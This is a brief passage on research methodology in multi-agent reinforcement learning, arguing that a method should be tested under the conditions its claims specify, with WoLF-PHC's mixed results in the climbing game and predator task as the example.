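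The test must also meet the conditions of the claim. If a method's designers say it works after tuning, a failure with default settings does not refute that claim. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that when a method fails under conditions it was not designed for, the failure shows a limit on where the method applies but does not necessarily invalidate it. For example, WoLF-PHC's failure in the climbing game refutes the claim that it can handle penalized mismatches in general, but it was still among the best methods in the predator task.
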